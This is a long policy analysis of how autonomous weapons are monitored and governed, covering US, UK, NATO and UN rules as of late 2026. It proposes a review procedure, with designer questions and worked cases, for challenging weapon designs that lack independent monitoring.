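Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but the legal review is still required. The directive also exempts some weapons, including operator-supervised ones that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would probably have qualified, even though their operators had a poor picture of the airspace. Exempt weapons must still be tested and have a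 display that shows the operator the system's status, but neither requirement guarantees a second source of information.

An opinion column, Blaze Media's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare*, argues that the US military already has a suitable framework in its weapons control statuses:

- "Weapons hold" permits engagement only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- "Weapons tight" permits it only against targets positively identified as hostile.
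- "Weapons free" permits it against anything not positively identified as friendly.

A commander could set an autonomous weapon to "free" or "tight" in a part of the Taiwan Strait with little civilian traffic, and to "hold" in central Tehran. This sensibly matches the weapon's authority to its surroundings, but a status does not detect errors. The Tornado shot down in 2003 had a silent transponder, so it could have counted as "not positively identified as friendly". Tightening the status during a mission also requires a working link to the weapon.

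### Changes in Washington during 2026

The directive dates from January 2023, and a replacement may be on the way. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum released that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The deadline fell in September, but there appears to have been no public report of a new version by December, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules. An unannounced version could still exist, since the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

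The Pentagon's 2020 "governable" principle calls for detecting unintended consequences and switching off AI that doesn't behave as intended. The directive repeats the principle, so it should apply to autonomous weapons while the 2023 text is in force. It is also unclear whether the update will keep, rewrite or drop the principle.

The targeting doctrine foresees AI starting actions while people monitor, and says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. The Bloomberg report quotes no definition of monitoring, so a person who sees only telemetry might count as a monitor.

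One passage in the doctrine comes close to describing independent observation. It suggests that AI could compare target data from several platforms to check whether the data are true. The loss of the F/A-18 suggests that this check would help much more if the platforms carried different kinds of sensors.

Several targeting experts also hope that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review, such as a school next to a military base. The Pentagon revised the doctrine weeks after announcing an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision reflected lessons from that war. A map check would help mostly before launch, because a map does not show a bus that has just arrived.

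The Pentagon has also changed who is responsible for these weapons. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* in early July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. A four-star officer will lead the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Project Agincourt is to prepare, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* in The Straits Times. In the speech announcing the command, Hegseth complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it."

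Creating a manager and a command does not by itself change what a weapon must be able to detect, though it could change who asks about it. Officials whose job is to field drones quickly have a reason to treat an outside monitor as a delay, which makes the separate senior review more important as a check on them.

Congress may add a statutory rule. Senator Mark Kelly put a provision in the annual defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but its approval does not make them law. A provision limited to authority over lethal force would leave the monitoring question open, because people can have that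 authority without being able to see what a weapon is doing.

### The guidebook for testers

The most detailed American advice is in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It is written mainly for independent government test teams and is explicitly not a directive, so programmes do not have to follow it.

The guidebook says that taking the operator out of continuous control shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. The designer has to anticipate unexpected events that an operator could have handled by improvising. The guidebook recommends methods that include run-time assurance, having testers attack the system as an enemy would, and separating critical software from the rest. These methods largely concern the weapon itself. The guidebook groups run-time assurance with methods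 for carrying out tests, so a buyer should not assume that a monitor used in testing will stay on the weapon in combat.

It also covers testing after the armed forces have accepted a weapon. Such testing could catch errors that only become visible across a fleet, if the test teams receive enough field data.

The guidebook lists poor requirements among the main difficulties, because requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or impossible to test. For example, testers cannot use the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as it stands. They would need a measurable requirement, such as that the operator receives a position from a source independent of the munition at least every five seconds (an illustrative figure). The directive does not provide one, so someone has to write it before the tests.

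The guidebook may not fully cover off-board monitors. It excludes both AI that performs roles outside an autonomous system and decision aids that do not physically act. A ground computer that uses AI to compare radar tracks with telemetry and warn the operator could fit either description. But the guidebook does cover how an autonomous system interacts with people and other systems, so a test team could examine the computer as part of those interactions.

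### Britain and NATO

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy from Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, people can either supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating limits beforehand.

The second option does not require a live monitor, so a munition with a small operating area, a short mission and a narrow list of targets might comply even if nobody could observe it after launch. As with Devitt's advance directives, this is easier to defend for a torpedo than for a munition over a town. To object to the latter, a reviewer would have to argue that preset limits are not appropriate to the context. The policy allows that argument but sets no threshold for when such limits become inappropriate.

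Its reliability principle adds that the ministry should regularly review and test how well an AI system performs, especially if the system learns or moves to a new setting. Such reviews, carried out over months or years, could reveal a rising error rate but would not stop a munition as it strays.

*JSP 936* (2024), the ministry's directive on dependable AI, turns the policy into instructions for the ministry's staff. It makes named senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI in their parts of the organisation and requires teams to manage risks throughout a system's life. The directive covers all AI in British defence, from office software to weapons, which partly explains why its requirements are general. Its published first part sets no rule on where a weapon's monitor should be. Spayne and colleagues try to provide something more specific to autonomous weapons by proposing a separate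 "safe to operate itself safely" approval.

NATO's first AI strategy, in 2021, included six principles of responsible use. One of them, governability, closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 "governable" principle, but small differences in wording matter for monitoring. Under the American text, AI capabilities should possess the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, which suggests that the system itself does the detecting. Under NATO's, AI applications need only "allow for" this ability, along with appropriate interaction between people and machines. An outside radar and an alert operator would easily fit NATO's wording, and an on-board monitor alone arguably could too.

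Both texts also require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Neither sets a time limit, so a system could comply even if its abort command usually arrives too late. NATO's principles are political commitments, so no court or inspector enforces them.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent the past three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group worked from a "rolling text" that its chair proposed in 2024, according to a UN transcript of the closing session.

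The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target. The parts need not all be on one vehicle, so a computer in a control station could belong to the system, and so could a monitor running on it. A rule that a "system" must detect its own errors would then not settle whether the monitor has to be on the platform, or even whether it has to be independent.

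The draft's main safeguard was "context appropriate human judgment and control", which ThePrint says was meant to make these weapons comply with the law of armed conflict. An ICRC working paper (2026) discusses a later draft, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as circulated on 7 July. That draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also set out four measures for human judgement and control, and required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

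The group finished in the early hours of 5 September. Its final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But it no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or to design and development. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

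These cuts could greatly affect monitoring. A munition can receive an abort command only if its designers gave it a receiver, and investigators can trace a decision only if something recorded it. A rule on use can still influence design, since an army that is allowed to use a weapon only under human control has a reason to buy weapons it can control. How strong that reason is depends on what states mean by control.

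States do not agree on what the references to control and judgement require. At the end of the talks, Türkiye put on record that they create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a UN transcript. This reading is compatible with most of the off-board monitoring described so far. Neither a radar crew that watches a munition and intervenes once an hour nor a transmitter that renews a time-limited permission provides constant direct control. But a state could also rely on Türkiye's reading to defend a weapon that nobody can observe or stop after launch.

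Support for binding rules is broad, although some major military powers oppose them. By September, 76 states, including 70 of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), wanted to negotiate a treaty. In October, 163 states voted for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW works by consensus, so a majority there cannot overrule the objectors.

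The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It wants them to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Even if the talks succeed, they are unlikely to produce a binding rule on monitoring before late 2028, and states would still have to ratify it.

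### The rules side by side

The table covers the texts as they stood in December 2026. "Open" means that a rule requires a result without specifying how or where to achieve it.

| Instrument | Binding? | On-board monitoring | Off-board monitoring | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Yes, for its parties | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but attackers must verify targets as far as feasible | Must cancel an attack when a problem becomes apparent; means open |
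| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, within the department | Implied by the limits on time and area | Status feedback to operators; no independent source required | Weapon must end the engagement or ask the operator |
| US "governable" principle | Through the directive, while its 2023 text applies | Detection required; location open | Detection required; location open | Must be possible to disengage or deactivate; means open |
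| Department of Defense test guidebook | No | Recommends run-time assurance in tests | Partly outside its scope | Advice only |
| US targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Official guidance; full text not public | No requirement reported | Foresees human monitoring and comparison of data from several platforms | No requirement reported |
| *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | Government policy, not law | Open | Real-time supervision is one option | Open |
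| *JSP 936* | Yes, within the ministry | Open | Open | Open |
| NATO principles | No, a political commitment | Detection required; location open | Detection required; location open | Must be possible to disengage or deactivate; means open |
| UN expert group's report (2026) | No | No separate requirement reported | Human control and judgement; details disputed | Depends on the meaning of control |

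The munition in the opening example could formally meet most of these rules. It has a boundary check, a status display and an abort command, and its maker could demonstrate all three to a reviewer while satellite navigation is working. The directive's requirement that weapons work against realistic countermeasures is probably the most likely to expose the problem, if testers send the munition false navigation signals and track it with their own radar.

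## How to challenge a design that lacks monitoring

Under the proposal in the first section, reviewers would challenge any design that lacks on-board and off-board monitoring before a state buys or uses it. None of the official texts in the previous section requires this, so reviewers need grounds for objecting to a design even when it breaks no rule.

An obvious place to look for a monitoring requirement is IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024). IEEE is an international association of engineers that writes technical standards. The framework covers human decisions throughout the life of autonomous military systems. Its published summary describes a way to identify the technical points that matter for legal compliance, ethical debate and human responsibility, but it does not mention monitoring. Designers do not have to comply with the framework, because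 it is only a white paper and IEEE lists no active standard from the group that wrote it.

*Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare involving artificial intelligence*, a 2019 ICRC blog post, comes closer. It lists 16 things a legal reviewer might assess, including whether ongoing monitoring of the weapon's software is feasible and how to prevent further use of the weapon once a critical safety feature has degraded. But the post does not distinguish monitors on the platform from monitors outside it, and it does not represent the ICRC's position. No authority has clearly adopted the demand for outside monitoring, so a challenger has to defend it with arguments.

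### Neither monitor, or not both

A design that "lacks on-board and off-board monitoring" could be missing both kinds or at least one of them. On the first reading, a reviewer would challenge only weapons with no monitoring at all, such as a simple mine. On the second, the reviewer would also challenge a drone that checks itself while nobody watches it, and a closely watched drone that has no checks of its own.

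The "neither" reading produces few challenges, and most people would agree with them. But a designer can avoid a challenge by adding a trivial self-test, and the munition in the opening example would pass because it has a boundary check. The two kinds of monitor also detect different failures, so one can't replace the other. The arguments so far therefore support the "both" reading.

Even under the "both" reading, the munition in the opening example would pass if reviewers only counted monitors. Its operator watches a screen from outside the platform, so by definition it has an off-board monitor, even though the screen shows only the platform's telemetry. Reviewers should count an off-board monitor only if at least one of its data sources does not depend on the platform and someone or something can act on what it detects.

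Under this condition, reviewers would have to challenge a great many weapons, including some that armed forces have used for decades. A challenge only requires the designer to explain why the design lacks monitoring, so the number of challenges is a weaker objection than it would be if a challenge meant refusal. For a torpedo that attacks a warship in empty water, the explanation might take a page.

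### What a challenge involves

A useful challenge names a failure. "This weapon has no outside monitor" invites a vague reply, whereas "Who will notice if false signals shift its position by six kilometres?" needs a specific one. The designer can justify the omission in four ways, each of which requires its own evidence:

- The failure cannot occur in the intended use. The designer has to show this under realistic conditions, including enemy interference.
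- The harm would be small, for example because the weapon operates far from people. This needs data on who is usually in the area.
- Another safeguard catches the failure. The designer has to show that the same cause would not disable that safeguard too.
- An outside monitor could not help. Measured times can prove this if they show that an abort command would arrive too late.

The designer should carry the burden of proof, having the test data and having chosen to leave out the monitor. Nobody can prove that a weapon will never fail, so the evidence only has to be as strong as the possible harm warrants. A weapon for use over a city needs far more evidence than one for use in the open ocean.

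The official who decides can then accept the design, accept it with limits, send it back for redesign or refuse it. Acceptance with limits will probably be the most common outcome and the easiest to abuse. It is easy to write in a manual that the munition may only be used in areas with friendly radar coverage, but a unit under attack may ignore that rule. The limit would be much harder to ignore if the munition needed a time-limited permission that only the radar unit could renew.

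### Who can raise a challenge, and who can overrule it

Conn, Assaad and Tessier's policy note builds on the IEEE framework and on the chain of responsibility, a model in which everyone who works with a system must take reasonable care that their own part is safe. After an incident, investigators search the system's whole life cycle for the point where somebody failed in that duty. Conn and colleagues compare this with aviation, where the main cause of a crash may date from long before the flight.

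The Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), an American think tank, also wants checks at every stage. It urged the Department of Defense to adopt a common framework that starts before development by examining the reasons for building a system at all. The table shows a proposal for how a challenge could fit into such a process. The offices involved would differ from country to country.

| Stage | Who raises the challenge | What they can still change | Who can overrule them |
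|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineer | Sensors, receiver, separate monitor | Programme manager, in writing |
| Purchase | Buyer | Requirements and contract | Senior official outside the programme |
| Testing | Tester | Test conditions and the standard for passing | Official who accepts the weapon into service |
| Legal review | Legal reviewer | Circumstances in which the state may use the weapon | Minister, who still cannot make an unlawful weapon lawful |
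| Use | Commander | Area, duration, targets and radar support | Higher commander |

Early challenges are cheaper because adding a receiver to a drawing costs much less than refitting a thousand munitions. But engineers often do not know where an army will use the weapon, so later reviewers need to ask the same questions again. Conn and colleagues also warn that the requirements negotiated in a contract may differ from those in the original design. If a buyer drops the data link to save money, for example, the engineers' earlier answers about aborting an attack no longer apply.

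The programme manager is poorly placed to judge an engineer's challenge, because a redesign would delay the manager's own project. If the manager overrules the challenge, the engineer should be able to take it to the test team. The commander who receives the finished weapon knows the area best but has the fewest options, because a commander cannot add a sensor and can only restrict the weapon or decline to use it.

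Urgency is the most likely reason for overruling a challenge. The American directive allows a waiver for this reason, and a state fighting an invasion may reasonably accept more risk than a state at peace. A waiver should have an end date, so that a wartime exception does not become the standard.

### Recording the accepted risk

An official who accepts a design without a monitor has not removed the danger. The risk passes to the commander who receives the weapon, and the commander may not know about it. The official should therefore sign a short record that stays with the weapon. For the munition in the opening example, it might read as follows (the details are an illustration):

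- **Missing monitor:** No independent check of position outside friendly radar coverage.
- **Possible failure:** False navigation signals could move the munition several kilometres without an alarm.
- **Evidence:** It left its area in 3 of 40 test flights with false signals.
- **Limits:** Use only within radar coverage and for no more than 15 minutes.
- **Disagreement:** The test team recommended a second source of position data.
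- **Accepted by:** Name, office and date.
- **Review:** After any software update, any stray flight or 12 months, whichever comes first.

Conn and colleagues propose that developers keep a database for each weapon, and this record could go in it. It would list each autonomous capability, its known risks, the outside networks and inputs it depends on, and what people at each stage should watch for. They expect most of these databases to be confidential, which need not be a problem if commanders and investigators can read them.

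A software update can also require a new legal review. States that review weapons generally treat a modified weapon as new if the change alters its behaviour in a legally significant way.

As with fleet records, an official who signs will find it hard to claim later that a failure was unforeseeable, so some officials will prefer not to ask about monitoring. The procedure should require an entry for every weapon, even if nobody has challenged the design, and treat a blank entry as a reason to withhold approval.

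### Eight questions for the designer

According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a person supervising an autonomous system needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a way to do it. The questions below cover these needs, along with shared causes of failure, records and later changes.

CNA (2021), an American research organisation, collected 565 possible risks from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and sorted them into 13 categories. Engineers could search this list for risks they have overlooked, but a review meeting needs a shorter one. The answers in the table are for a loitering munition, and their figures are illustrative.

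| Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which failures can the on-board monitor not detect? | "A slow drift in position, a wrong target match, and civilians who arrive before the camera can see them." | "It detects all known faults." |
| 2. What do the monitor and the weapon share? | "The battery and the airframe. The monitor has its own processor and matches the ground to a map." | "They are separate software modules." |
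| 3. Which outside source shows what the weapon is doing? | "Brigade radar, accurate to 50 metres. This map shows where hills block it." | "The operator can see its position at all times." |
| 4. Who compares this with the mission limits? | "A ground computer, which alerts an officer who has no other task and can order an abort." | "There is always a human on the loop." |
| 5. Can an abort command arrive in time? | "In 95 of 100 trials, detection, decision and abort took less than ten seconds in total. The dive lasts twelve." | "The link has a delay of 0.2 seconds." |
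| 6. What happens if an enemy jams or imitates the link? | "After a minute without a valid renewal, it starts no new attack. We tested this with jamming and recorded commands." | "The link is encrypted." |
| 7. What evidence remains after an attack? | "The munition sends its software version, target location and last image before diving. The radar unit keeps its track." | "The munition keeps a complete log." |
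| 8. What could make this approval out of date? | "A software update or a new operating area. Either one requires new tests." | "The manufacturer provides regular updates." |

The inadequate answers could all be true. Encryption, for example, helps against false commands but not against jamming. If a designer answers "nobody" to the fourth question, the reviewer at least learns where the weapon needs limits.

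Designers may object that an outsider cannot judge a neural network that even its makers do not fully understand. Verdiesen's 2024 dissertation, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, partly answers this objection. It adapts the existing "Glass Box" approach, which treats the weapon as a black box and checks only behaviour that people can observe from outside.

The method starts by turning values into norms and observable requirements. An operator or a computer then checks whether the weapon meets those requirements, for example by flagging a drone that leaves its planned path. The operators have to follow norms too, so the monitoring covers their procedures before and after the mission as well as the drone's flight. A reviewer can demand this monitoring even if the software is secret, although a weapon that attacks the right target for the wrong reason would still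 pass the checks.

### The questions applied to four weapons

The table gives plausible short answers for four types of weapon. Individual models will differ.

| Question | Naval mine | Ship's close-in gun | Loitering munition | Uncrewed combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Failures that it cannot detect | A civilian ship that resembles its target | A friendly aircraft that flies like a missile | A false position, or a surrender | A wrong target match, or new orders |
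| 2. Shared parts | Almost everything | Its own radar and computer | Satellite receiver and airframe | Fewer, if it has room for separate equipment |
| 3. Outside source | Usually none | The ship's other sensors | Friendly radar, within range | Radar or a nearby crewed aircraft |
| 4. Who compares | Nobody after laying | The ship's crew | The operator, with radar data | A controller or pilot |
| 5. Time to stop it | None without a receiver | Too little for the first burst | Enough while it circles, very little in a dive | Often enough while the link works |
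| 6. Lost link | Stays active until a timer or flat battery stops it | Unlikely, because it is on the ship | Depends on its programming | Can return to base |
| 7. Evidence | Wreckage | The ship's recordings | Transmissions and outside tracks | Outside tracks, and its own log if it returns |
| 8. Likely changes | New shipping routes | New types of friendly aircraft | New software | New software and missions |

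### The naval mine and other long-accepted weapons

Naval mines do worst on these questions, yet navies have used them for well over a century. Conn and colleagues note that most definitions of autonomous weapons also cover some existing weapons that states have judged lawful. A drone maker could fairly ask why a reviewer should challenge a drone for lacking an outside monitor if mines are allowed to lack one.

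However, states accepted mines only with conditions. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine contact mines requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. If anchored mines cease to be under surveillance, the state that laid them must warn shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. The treaty therefore treats the loss of surveillance as a danger that requires another safeguard, though it does not demand permanent surveillance. States can also withdraw their acceptance, as many did for anti-personnel landmines.

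The location matters as much as the mine. Suppose that a minefield wrongly attacks one in every 10,000 civilian ships that pass. In a strait with 100 such ships a day, it would hit one about every 100 days. In remote water with one ship a week, it would hit one about every 192 years. (These figures are an illustration.)

A reviewer could accept an unmonitored mine in remote, deep water if the navy announces the danger zone and the mine switches itself off after a set time. If the same mine is meant for a busy strait, the reviewer should require a redesign or reject it. The long history of mines is weak support for leaving a flying drone unmonitored, because nobody can mark off the drone's danger zone as precisely.

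### The close-in gun

The gun's designer has the best reason to leave out an outside check on each engagement, because an abort would come too late to prevent the first mistake. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who argue for meaningful human control over weapons, accept that milder forms of control may be enough for some defensive systems.

Even when the engagement is fast, the designer should still use outside information before it begins. The ship's other sensors can track a friendly helicopter, and its combat system can block the gun from firing near the helicopter. As an illustration, if the helicopter flies at 70 m/s and its track is two seconds old, the blocked zone needs a radius of at least 140 metres. The zone also prevents the gun from firing at an enemy missile that approaches through it.

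A reviewer should probably accept the gun with limits. The crew should switch it on only when they expect an attack, and they should test the no-fire zones with the ship's own aircraft before relying on them.

### The loitering munition and the cost objection

The munition in the opening example fails the second and third questions because it has a shared satellite receiver and a display that shows only telemetry. A reviewer should send it back for redesign and ask for at least a radar track on the operator's screen and a permission that expires. If the army needs the munition before the changes are ready, it could accept short missions within radar coverage.

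Makers of cheap drones will answer that they cannot afford monitoring. A second navigation system that costs $5,000 is impractical on a $1,000 drone, and an army that needs thousands of drones may have to choose between monitoring them and having enough of them.

Many drones can share an outside monitor. The EU's European Defence Agency describes a fictional pilot flying a drone close to her own troops. She keeps the autonomous attack mode off because jamming could cut the link and the drone's software cannot tell friend from foe. A teammate updates her on the target area, which another drone has been watching from high above.

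Whether sharing is affordable depends mostly on how long the observer survives. Suppose an observation drone costs $50,000 and watches ten attacks on each flight. If it lasts 100 flights, it adds $50 to the cost of each attack. If the enemy shoots it down after five, it adds $1,000 and doubles the price of using a $1,000 attack drone. Low prices also make errors more common in total, because armies buy more drones. If 1 attack in 1,000 hits the wrong target, an army that uses 100,000 drones will make about 100 such mistakes. (All these prices and rates are illustrations.)

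Cost is a valid objection to requiring every drone to carry expensive equipment, but not to monitoring with radar or observation drones that troops already have. Deep in enemy territory, where an observer would not survive, cost and danger may justify operating without one, but only with limits such as a fixed military target well away from civilians.

### The combat aircraft and Wood's argument

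An uncrewed combat aircraft is expensive enough to justify separate computers, a good data link and a recorder, so its maker can't cite cost as a reason to omit them. A reviewer could accept its use alongside crewed aircraft if someone other than an already busy pilot is assigned to monitor it. A mission deep in enemy airspace is harder to judge, because the aircraft doesn't transmit, to avoid detection, and nobody can stop it.

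Wood (2026) argues that it can be permissible to use autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop, which Wood calls "off-the-loop" systems. Critics say that these systems lack meaningful human control. Wood replies that some definitions of such control are disguised bans, because they rule out full autonomy from the start. Wood argues that people can exercise control beforehand by setting the weapon's limits and target parameters and by tying each launch to a human decision. The weapon is then "will-extending", meaning that it carries out what its user has decided. With "will-offloading" systems, by contrast, people hand over the decision itself, as the name suggests.

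Wood gives the example of a smart thermostat that keeps its owner comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, but a visiting colleague has a condition that makes the cold dangerous. Wood says that even if the owner can change the setting only in the early morning, the thermostat is under the owner's control, and the owner is at fault for forgetting the colleague.

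This is a good argument about responsibility. A commander who launches an aircraft with clear limits cannot blame the machine for attacking what those limits allowed. The argument is also sufficient reason to reject a rule that would forbid every weapon without live human oversight.

It does much less to show that a weapon can do without monitoring, because limits control a weapon only if it can detect whether it is within them. The thermostat in Wood's example works properly. If its sensor read ten degrees too high, the owner would still be responsible for the setting, but the room would be ten degrees colder than that setting. Similarly, the munition in the opening example had the kind of limits that Wood recommends, but it left its area because it measured its own position wrongly.

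Wood also assumes that states act in good faith, which includes making a reasonable effort to review whether new weapons are lawful. Asking a designer to justify leaving out a monitor fits into that review, so Wood's position is compatible with the challenge proposed here.

For the deep mission, the reviewer's decision should depend on how much the commander has settled before launch. If the target is a runway at known coordinates and the aircraft arrives within an hour, the reviewer could accept the lack of an outside monitor, provided the aircraft has a tested way to check its position without satellites. If the aircraft is to search a populated region for mobile launchers for six hours, the commander has left too much undecided, and the information used to set the limits will go out of date. The reviewer should refuse that mission but could still approve the aircraft for others.
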